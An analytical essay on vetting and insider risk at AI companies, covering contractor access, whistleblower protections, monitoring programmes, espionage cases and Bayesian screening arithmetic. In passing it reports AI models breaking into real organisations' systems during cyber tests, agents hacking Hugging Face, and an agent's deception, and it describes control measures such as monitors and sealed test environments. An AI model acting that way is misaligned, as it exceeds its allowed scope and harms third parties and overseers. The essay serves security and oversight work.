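Many contractors work for an outside firm, so the AI company may have an agreement with the firm and know little about the individuals. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

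One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used this person's credentials and worked out where Claude Mythos was located from details leaked in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to avoid detection. The source also said the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

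Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had found no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It is unclear what the investigation concluded, or what vetting, if any, the contractor's employee had undergone.

In an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the security executive David Lindner said that Anthropic had shared the model with about 40 companies and that thousands of their staff probably had access. He thought a leak "was bound to happen", and simple arithmetic supports this. If 3,000 people have access and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Vetting that halved each person's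 risk would lower this only to 78%, while limiting access to 300 people, without extra vetting, would lower it to 26%.

A contracting firm's policies and certificates show how it intends to handle secrets, but not who will handle them. The hiring company's agreement should therefore require the firm to name each person who gets access, give them the same checks as the company's own contractors, and report the day they leave. The same terms should bind any subcontractor, as the SL5 draft requires for suppliers.

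Better vetting might still have missed the forum member, who apparently had a real job and credentials. The group also needed a login with more access than it should have had and a model location that outsiders could guess. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) stresses that the techniques were ordinary and well known.

### Duties between firms

A firm can also cause harm when all its people are honest. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, Irregular. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

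Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four came from tests built by the same partner. That partner, Irregular, specialises in AI security, and its chief technology officer contributed to the SL5 draft, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the cases.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These organisations should run cyber tests in a sealed environment, without internet access by default, and verify the settings before every test. They should first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision. During the test, a monitor should watch the model and, if the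 model leaves the agreed scope, end the test and alert a person.

The original misunderstanding could still happen under these practices unless the contract specifies who performs each check. For the same reason, the SL5 draft calls for purchasing contracts to identify who is responsible for information security. A clause might require the partner to send the AI company a signed record of the network settings before each test, and bar the test from starting until someone at the company has confirmed them. A background check on Irregular's staff would not have verified those settings.

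### OpenAI's exit agreements

Secrecy terms can also stop people from warning others about danger. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

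OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it wouldn't do so, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators.

A ban on criticism protects a company's reputation, which is a much weaker reason for silence than keeping a working bypass from attackers. It can also harm security, because an employee who can't safely raise a concern with a regulator may instead send documents to a journalist, and those documents could contain technical details that weren't needed to explain the concern.

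Contractors usually have no equity to lose, but a company can put similar pressure on them by declining to renew a six-month contract. A remote researcher who has few other contacts in the field may stay silent to keep a reference, even if the agreement allows them to speak.

### Whistleblower protection for contractors

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some people who report dangers from the most advanced AI models. It bans contracts that prevent a "covered employee" from reporting certain risks to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The reported danger must stem from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or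 over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Employees outside this group can still report violations of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee might deter a company more, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages.

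SB 53 doesn't protect contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators removed them while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. This is a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors to test models and look for ways around safeguards. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A part-time tester or an outside evaluator would have a much weaker case.

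Researchers who live abroad may also fall outside the protections, which apply only to people whose employment contract is under California law. Companies often hire overseas staff under local law. The California law requires employers to inform remote employees of their rights, according to the National Law Review, but this doesn't extend those rights to contractors.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced on 15 May 2025, would cover more people, protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double the pay they lost. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

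According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, the bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to suppress disclosures. This could conflict with the advice to use arbitration for leaks abroad, so a careful contract would exempt whistleblower claims from arbitration. Even if the bill passes, the researcher in Nairobi might not benefit, because US courts generally presume that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so.

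The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields contractors from liability under American trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't stop a client from ending their contract, and it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed contractors and subcontractors' staff who report breaches of EU law, which helps testers in the EU more than those elsewhere.

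A company can fill much of the gap itself by writing the same reporting rights that employees have into its contractor agreements. The agreement could name a regulator and an independent lawyer who may receive confidential material, and commit the company to paying the rest of the contract if it retaliates. The contractor might have to sue from another country to enforce that commitment, but the company, unlike the contractor in the leak example, would be able to pay.

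## Monitoring and limited access after hiring

A contract can give a company the right to inspect a researcher's devices and logs, but this only helps if someone does the inspecting. Some companies therefore run an insider-risk programme, in which a dedicated team watches for signs that an insider has caused harm or might soon do so. A company can also limit how much each person could take, which reduces the damage if the team misses something.

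### How an insider-risk programme works

Monitoring is a repeating cycle. Software logs what people do on the company's systems, such as which files they open and where they send them. The software flags a change in someone's behavior, or a colleague notices one. Security, legal and personnel staff review the change, decide how to act, and use what they learned to adjust the alerts.

Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, a job advert offering up to $305,000 a year, describes much of this process. The investigator sorts through alerts, analyses logs, interviews employees and works with the legal, personnel and IT teams. The logs come from three kinds of software. One gathers logs from many systems in one place, another looks for confidential data leaving the company, and a third compares people's behaviour with their usual habits. The investigator also monitors outside threats to employees,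 because a government or criminal might put honest staff under pressure.

Suppose the researcher in Nairobi normally opens about 20 test transcripts a day and one night opens 900. The investigator gets an alert and asks the researcher's manager whether there is a new deadline. If there isn't, the legal team checks how much further the investigator is allowed to look. The personnel team may also know that the researcher has just resigned. The company could then ask for an explanation, close the folder, suspend the account or call the police.

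Most alerts will be false. In a company with 2,000 staff, a rule that wrongly flags each person on one working day in 500 produces four false alerts a day, or about 1,000 a year. At half an hour each, checking them takes less than a third of one investigator's time. The bigger danger is that an investigator who has heard hundreds of innocent explanations will believe a false one.

Short contracts make monitoring harder because the software needs time to learn what is normal for a person, and a six-week contract may end first. The company would do better to write down the expected hours, locations and files when the contract starts, and look for departures from those. Comparing a newcomer with colleagues would work less well, because someone in another time zone will look odd next to people in London.

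### Anthropic's policy on insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The security measures included two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so these limits give security staff time to notice a theft.

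About a week before the launch, Anthropic changed the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", roughly meaning people who already have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, criticised the change as a weakening of the standard, since many technical employees might have such access.

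The people the standard left out are the ones best placed to steal weights, though it still covered other insiders, and Anthropic may do more than its policy requires. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it presented many of its plans for stronger security as public goals rather than binding commitments, and said it would report its progress on them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The most prominent recent accusation against an insider at an AI company concerns someone who worked in the office. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive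 conference room that Alfozan had no authority to enter.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a specialist OpenAI team found the recorder while sweeping the room for listening devices. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. The FBI says the new camera filmed Alfozan the following week as he checked behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and another recorder elsewhere in the building.

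OpenAI coordinated the timing of the suspect's dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Before the arrest, it restricted his access, took back his equipment and put him on leave. If the footage shows what the FBI says it does, he could still get into the conference room on 5 October, five days after the discovery. A company in this position has to choose between cutting off a suspect's access immediately and gathering evidence while the suspect feels safe.

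Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building recorders and encrypting audio, and an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites a court filing alleging that he also looked up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors later added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

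Prosecutors accuse him of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge is narrower than espionage and carries up to five years in prison. The complaint contains no explanation of why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The Associated Press reported that a judge first kept Alfozan in jail and questioned whether the Saudi government would repay his bond if he fled. On 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge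 Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

The bond is also a way of vouching for Alfozan with money. He is to pay half himself, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). On 3 December, while he was free, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that prosecutors would ask a judge that day to send him back to jail.

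### Physical presence as grounds for trust

Alfozan's background would have looked very familiar to a San Francisco employer. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, held a green card since 2020, and had a citizenship interview due in November. He had also worked at Meta for five years. Under the deemed-export rules, he counted the same as an American.

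If the allegations are true, he had the opportunity because he was on site. A remote researcher can't plug a recorder into a television in San Francisco. They can record any video meeting they attend without special equipment, but they have to be invited, and the company can limit who is.

The office also helped OpenAI catch a suspect. Staff could search the room, check corridor footage and install a camera, and the FBI could arrest the suspect nine days after the discovery. If the suspect had been remote, the company would have had the logs but no room to search, and perhaps no police force willing to help. Having people on site seems more useful for investigating them than for deciding beforehand whether to trust them.

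One unproven case can't show whether office staff are more or less dangerous than remote staff. If an AI company's staff mostly work in offices, most of its insider threats will too, even if being there does reduce the risk. Anthropic, for example, says in its advert that it currently expects all staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time.

An employer can also be wrong about whether an employee is on site. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with technology companies based in China. According to the US indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in December 2023 so that he seemed to be at work when he was in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

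The badge log accurately recorded that a badge was used, but not who used it, and a login with a security key has the same limit. Ding also got around Google's checks on outgoing files. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. He did this for about a year from May 2022, and Google didn't begin to uncover it until December 2023.

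Google could have compared the badge log with other records, such as where the employee's laptop was connecting from. If someone's badge opens a door in California while their laptop connects from Beijing, at least one of the two records is misleading. The same comparison works for remote staff, whose laptop, phone and calendar should all show roughly the same location. It will also flag people who forgot to mention a holiday, so the employer should first ask the person to explain the mismatch.

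### Splitting the work

A company can reduce the need for trust by giving each person only part of the sensitive material. OpenAI's turnstiles and tented-off project spaces keep on-site staff from overhearing other teams' conversations or reading their whiteboards. Software needs similar restrictions. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their job.

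The size of that store may once have discouraged snooping, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store doesn't contain the model weights.

The benefit of splitting access depends on how many people would otherwise see everything. Suppose ten people test a model's safeguards, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking whatever they can see. If all ten can see every bypass, the chance that the whole collection leaks is about 9.6%. If each can see only a different tenth, the chance that something leaks is the same, but each leak exposes only a tenth of the collection. The expected loss falls from about 9.6% of the material to 1%.

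One person doing all the work alone would also give an expected loss of 1%. Splitting a job that one person could do among ten therefore gains nothing, unless the complete set is worth much more to an attacker than its parts. That is plausible for a weapon design, where one missing step can make the rest useless, but less so for bypasses, since an attacker may need only one that works.

Splitting also makes research worse. Someone who sees a tenth of the bypasses may not notice that they all exploit the same flaw. The company could let remote researchers work on separate parts and have one or two trusted people on site look for patterns, though those people would then have access to the whole collection.

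### Locked-down desktops and logged queries

With a locked-down remote desktop, the researcher's laptop shows the screen of a computer on the company's premises. The researcher can type, click and read, but the company turns off downloading, printing and copying to the laptop. The company can also display the researcher's name faintly across the screen, so a leaked photo identifies whoever took it.

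This protects large files better than short pieces of information. Someone who displayed a one-terabyte file of weights as text and photographed 5,000 characters a second would need more than six years to copy it. They could go far faster with a program that displayed the data as dense patterns, so the company must also control which programs can read the weights. A bypass that fits in one paragraph could be captured in a single photo or memorised.

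Remote desktops are a good way to let people abroad study a model's internals, because the main danger in that work is theft of the weights. They protect transcripts about biological weapons less well. The company could blank out the dangerous steps in those transcripts before remote researchers see them, and have someone on site judge whether the steps are correct.

The logs of questions and answers that Khawam and Schnabel recommend for export control are also useful here. After a leak, they show who had seen the leaked text. They can also reveal unusual interests, such as a tester of medical advice asking how the company stores its weights. But the questions about meeting rooms and calendars that prosecutors attribute to Alfozan could have come from anyone planning a meeting. His alleged questions about recorders went to an outside chatbot under someone else's name, so an ordinary company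 log would not have recorded them.

A query limit is a useful addition to logging because it works even if nobody reads the log. A tester who needs 200 answers a day doesn't need permission to request 20,000, which might be enough to start training a copy of the model.

### Digital escorts

For the riskiest tasks, a company can have someone watch the researcher work. Microsoft tried a version of this on a large scale. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had for years helped to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the US Defense Department. They couldn't enter the systems themselves, so Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", typed in commands on the engineers' instructions.

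Many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. One escort told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell whether they had. A former Microsoft engineer said an escort would run a harmful program without suspicion if it had an innocent name such as "fix_servers.sh".

Microsoft said it had other safeguards, including code reviews, and soon stopped using engineers in China to support Defense Department systems. ProPublica didn't establish that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. The supervision was still poor, because a clearance is evidence of an escort's honesty, not of the technical skill the escort needed to judge whether someone else's commands were safe.

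An AI company that supervises a remote researcher should choose a supervisor who could do the work themselves. The supervisor must read the code before it runs and be free to refuse it without getting into trouble for delays. Constant one-to-one supervision roughly doubles the staff time. The company can reduce this by letting routine commands from an approved list run automatically and having the supervisor review the rest. If 90% of the commands are on the list, the supervisor reads one in ten. However, a hostile researcher will look for ways to cause harm with the approved commands.

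### Six days at OpenAI

Some material is too sensitive for any of these methods, so the researcher has to travel to it. For example, OpenAI let three outsiders study the behavior of AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt, the critic of Anthropic's insider policy, came from Redwood Research under a contract with METR.

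OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice when the team needed more data. The team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and spoke to staff (Greenblatt, 2026). It couldn't query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI paid for the AI models the team used in its analysis.

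The agreement limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact the report. According to the published version, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

These terms protect a company well, because it knows exactly who came, what they saw and for how long. But they also make the research harder. To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three team members would have had to read about 72 long transcripts a day. The team relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read them, and found that one model's account of an agent's deception was substantially misleading.

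Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the questions and could refuse the team access next time. Their complaint about the scope is fair, because a company has a security reason to hide the details of a safeguard but much less reason to stop trusted visitors from judging whether it worked. The statement about redactions is a good partial remedy, since it lets the investigators warn readers if the company removes something important.

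Short visits could suit researchers who live far away. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, could plan the analysis at home, spend a week or two on site and write the report after returning, provided they can get a visa. The company would still need to review their notes before they left, and they would need another trip to check a forgotten detail.

### Privacy and dissent

Monitoring is more intrusive when the researcher works from home. A webcam used to check who is at the desk can also film children and visitors, and monitoring software on a personal laptop can expose medical or family messages. The company can avoid much of this by supplying a separate laptop and monitoring the systems that hold the sensitive material. Logs from those systems record what the researcher did with the files, which is usually what an investigator needs to know.

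The law also limits monitoring, and the limits vary by country. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his messages at work. The court considered, among other things, whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. Clear notice is sensible elsewhere too, partly because people are less likely to misuse systems they know are logged.

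Dissent is a harder problem because an honest critic, like a thief, may be angry with management, collect documents and contact outsiders. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI employees had been warning senior leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. A programme that treated complaints as a sign of disloyalty would have flagged these employees, who were trying to fix the problem.

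Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said in an interview that year that the company had reprimanded him for sharing with the board a memo about its poor security. He said OpenAI later went through his messages and documents and fired him over an alleged leak. OpenAI has said that his security concerns didn't lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and colleagues who hear such a story may keep quiet.

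A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what investigators may look for. Criticism of management shouldn't trigger an alert, and investigators shouldn't open messages to a lawyer or regulator. Whistleblower law already protects some of those messages. The company could also require approval from both the legal and personnel teams before anyone reads an employee's private messages. Investigators are insiders too, with access to almost everyone's files, so someone outside their team should regularly review a log of their searches.

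## How much the checks tell together

After checking an applicant's identity, records and writing, and the people who vouch for the applicant, an organisation has to combine the results into one decision. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the likelihood ratios of the separate checks. That works only if the checks fail independently, and a capable attacker can arrange for them to fail together.

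### Four checks on an invented pool

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants for sensitive remote work is hostile, and a background check comes back clean for 95% of honest applicants and 70% of hostile ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 70/95, or about 0.74, so it lowers the chance that an applicant is hostile from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,360.

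The organisation then adds three more checks. Nearly all honest applicants pass the identity check, and the few who fail have expired passports or broken cameras. Of the hostile applicants, 40% also pass, using their own names or a willing stand-in. In the second check, 40% of honest applicants and 20% of hostile ones have a five-year public writing record. The 20% figure would fit a hostile group split evenly between the state agents and the salary-seeking impostors of the earlier example. In the third, half of the honest applicants and a fifth of the hostile ones have a trusted person to vouch for them.

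| Check | Honest who pass | Hostile who pass | Honest left | Hostile left | Risk among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Background check | 95% | 70% | 949,050 | 700 | 1 in 1,360 |
| Identity check | 98% | 40% | 930,069 | 280 | 1 in 3,320 |
| Five-year record | 40% | 20% | 372,028 | 56 | 1 in 6,640 |
| Trusted voucher | 50% | 20% | 186,014 | 11 | 1 in 16,600 |

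If the checks are independent, the four ratios multiply to about 0.06, which is a large reduction in risk. But together the checks also turn away 81% of all honest applicants. The identity check cuts the risk by more than half and turns away 2% of the honest applicants who reach it, while requiring a writing record only halves the risk and turns away 60% of them.

### One false identity that passes everything

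Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 hostile applicants each have a complete false life, with a passport, clean records, five years of posts and someone who sincerely vouches for them. All 100 pass all four checks. The other 900 must then pass less often to keep each check's overall pass rate the same as in the table. Two thirds of them pass the background check, a third pass the identity check, and a ninth pass each of the last two. Only two or three of the 900 pass all four.

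About 102 hostile applicants then remain instead of 11, and the risk is about 1 in 1,820 instead of 1 in 16,600. An organisation that tested each check separately would not detect the problem, because each check works as well as before.

The record and the voucher now add almost nothing. Among applicants who pass the background and identity checks but have neither a record nor a voucher, the risk is about 1 in 1,770, nearly the same as for someone who has everything. It is this low because nobody with a complete false life is in that group.

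In a still worse case, the same fifth of hostile applicants would pass all four checks, leaving 200 of them, or about 1 in 930 of the remaining applicants. The organisation would turn away four fifths of both groups and end up with a slightly riskier pool than before.

Real checks probably overlap, since they often depend on the same facts. A stolen name can defeat both the identity check and the background check, and people vouch for an author because they have read the author's work. In the XZ Utils case, Jia Tan's record of useful patches won over the maintainer. Honest applicants who pass one check are also more likely to pass another, because people who write a lot also meet people who can vouch for them, so the organisation would lose fewer honest applicants than the table suggests.

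Another check helps against a false life only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. A second search of the same records would catch none of the 100. Suppose instead that the organisation independently finds a former colleague and asks about specific events, and that this catches half of the remaining hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. The risk would then fall to about 1 in 3,450.

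### When access is worth the risk

Whether 1 in 1,820 is low enough depends on the task. A simple rule is to grant access when:

expected benefit > chance of betrayal × harm from betrayal

The benefit of giving a remote researcher the task is how much better off everyone is than under the next best arrangement, such as giving it to someone on site. The harm is whatever the researcher could add to what an attacker can already do. The figures below are also invented, and are based on the assumption that every hostile person will betray the organisation if given the chance.

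| Task for the same applicant | Benefit | Harm | Expected loss at 1 in 1,820 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query an unreleased model, with a daily limit | $100,000 | $20 million | $11,000 | Grant |
| Study its internals through a controlled interface | $300,000 | $200 million | $110,000 | Grant |
| Hold a copy of its weights | $500,000 | $5 billion | $2.7 million | Refuse |

The organisation can trust an applicant enough for one task but not for another, and can say so without accusing them of anything, because the applicant is no less trustworthy in the last row than in the first.

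Wrongly assuming that the checks are independent would change the last decision. At an estimated risk of 1 in 16,600, below the break-even risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from sharing the weights is about $300,000. That is less than the benefit, so the organisation would share them. The controlled interface avoids this problem by reducing the harm, which is often easier than learning more about the person.

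The rule works least well when the possible harm is greatest. Nobody can estimate the harm from a leaked weapon design to within a factor of ten, and most of it would fall on people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore grant access too readily. If it counts only its own benefits, it will grant access too rarely, because the public also gains when a researcher finds a dangerous flaw before release.

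### The polygraph calculation

The best-known real calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council for the US government, considers 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, the same base rate as in the invented pool. The review assumes that the polygraph is more accurate than the evidence supports.

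| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the sensitive setting, only about 1 in 200 people who fail is a spy. On the strict setting, about 1 in 20 is, but most spies pass.

A pass on the sensitive setting would lower the risk to about 1 in 4,200, so this hypothetical polygraph is far more informative than the invented background check. Even so, the National Research Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. An AI company should be at least as cautious about weaker signs, such as odd working hours or a foreign degree.

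Real polygraphs probably do worse. In all 57 studies behind the accuracy estimates, examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a staged crime, whereas screening questions are vague and cover a whole career. A trained spy may also be able to control their responses. Some evidence suggests that truthful people can react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or are already under suspicion. This is a particular concern for applicants from countries that security staff distrust.

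Doctors handle a similar problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up, and advised that a failed test should at most prompt a detailed investigation. It saw good theoretical reasons for combining several kinds of screening, but found no serious studies of how well this works. Nobody, therefore, had properly measured the overlap between checks, which made such a difference in the invented pool.

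The US Energy Department later reduced its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but someone who fails is no more likely to be a spy unless spies are more common in the smaller group. The better reason to focus on the most sensitive jobs is that a spy there does more harm.

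### When spies decide to spy

Screening before hiring can find only people who are already hostile. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted in US courts of offences involving the removal of defence material. Nine had sought a particular job to take material. The researchers found no evidence of this for the other 74 (89%).

That doesn't prove all 74 started out loyal, because the study used only public sources. But some of the nine may have become disloyal after they were hired, since the category included people who refused a promotion so they could keep their access to secrets.

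Interviews with spies support the same conclusion. Fischer's *Espionage* describes a US government project that questioned 30 convicted spies in prison. None of them had entered a position of trust intending to spy. But they had all agreed to take part, and a planted agent might be less willing to talk.

The earlier claim that Ana Montes was the only convicted American spy to enter government with hostile intent looks too strong. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 offenders, also covers Kendall Myers. Cuba recruited Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets, and he became a State Department analyst in 1985. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, had become a Cuban agent as a graduate student, years before she worked as a government lawyer. Planted insiders seem to be a small minority, but an intelligence service can recruit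 a student with a real name and a clean past years before that student applies for a sensitive job.

Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* lists four conditions for betrayal: an opportunity, a motive, a way past the person's inhibitions, and a trigger such as a divorce or the loss of a job. An interviewer can learn something about motives and inhibitions, but the trigger often hasn't happened yet.

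Some recruits are honest when hired but turn hostile later, which limits what any pre-employment check can achieve. Suppose 1 in 2,000 honest recruits in the invented pool turns hostile during the contract. The total risk from someone who passed all four checks is then about 1 in 950. Even perfect screening would leave a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is five times the break-even risk for sharing the weights.

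An employer may notice the most common trigger, a problem at work, even when the researcher is remote. A manager who demotes a researcher, for example, can know that this is a risky moment. Jaros and colleagues found that work problems, such as a demotion or a refused request for leave, had contributed to 20 of the 83 cases. Relationship trouble contributed to eight, and a bereavement or other personal loss to four. Public records may make work problems easier to find than private ones, so the true gap could be smaller.

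The study gives less support to checking for debts. Money was the most common motive, but only 21 of the offenders showed any of the financial warning signs that US clearance officials look for. Jaros and colleagues concluded that the motive was usually greed, which a credit check doesn't reveal.

The evidence about foreign ties is also incomplete. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that 39% of Americans arrested for espionage had foreign relatives. It reports that this is substantially higher than the share among cleared staff in general but doesn't give that share, so the likelihood ratio is unknown. In most cases the relative had nothing to do with the recruitment, and most relatives were in or from friendly countries.

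### Interviews and references

Psychologists have studied hiring methods for decades, but mostly to predict job performance. They express the result as a correlation, where 0 means a method predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts structured interviews at 0.42, the highest of the methods it compares. In these interviews, all applicants answer the same questions. Unstructured interviews, which are closer to an ordinary chat, reach only 0.19.

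Results vary a lot around these averages. A structured interview would score below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten. Integrity tests, questionnaires meant to measure honesty, average 0.31 but can fall to almost zero.

Combining methods helps with ordinary hiring. Sackett and colleagues found that combinations of five common methods had an average correlation of 0.47 with job performance, higher than any of the five alone. This may not hold for spies, because an intelligence service can prepare an applicant's answers to all five. Good performance is also a poor guide to loyalty, since a spy has good reason to work hard and keep the job.

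The evidence on references is thinner. The US government's personnel office (OPM) says in *Reference Checking* that references help predict performance and staff turnover, and that asking the same prepared questions about every applicant makes them much more useful. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* calls the validity of references moderate at best.

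*Reference checks*, by the recruitment vendor Join, cites a 1984 analysis that found a correlation of 0.26 for unstructured reference checks. This figure may be too high, because Sackett and colleagues found that many older estimates for other methods were. For security work, a reference is probably most useful for facts the employer can check against another source, such as what the applicant worked on and why they left.

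### Whether meeting someone exposes a lie

On average, people are only slightly better than a coin toss at telling lies from truths, though many believe they could spot a liar. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people, who judged correctly 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

An impression that someone is honest has a likelihood ratio of 53/61, or 0.87. It would lower a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,150, a smaller reduction than the invented background check gives. An impression that someone is lying has a ratio of only 1.2. People also look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, as most honest job applicants do.

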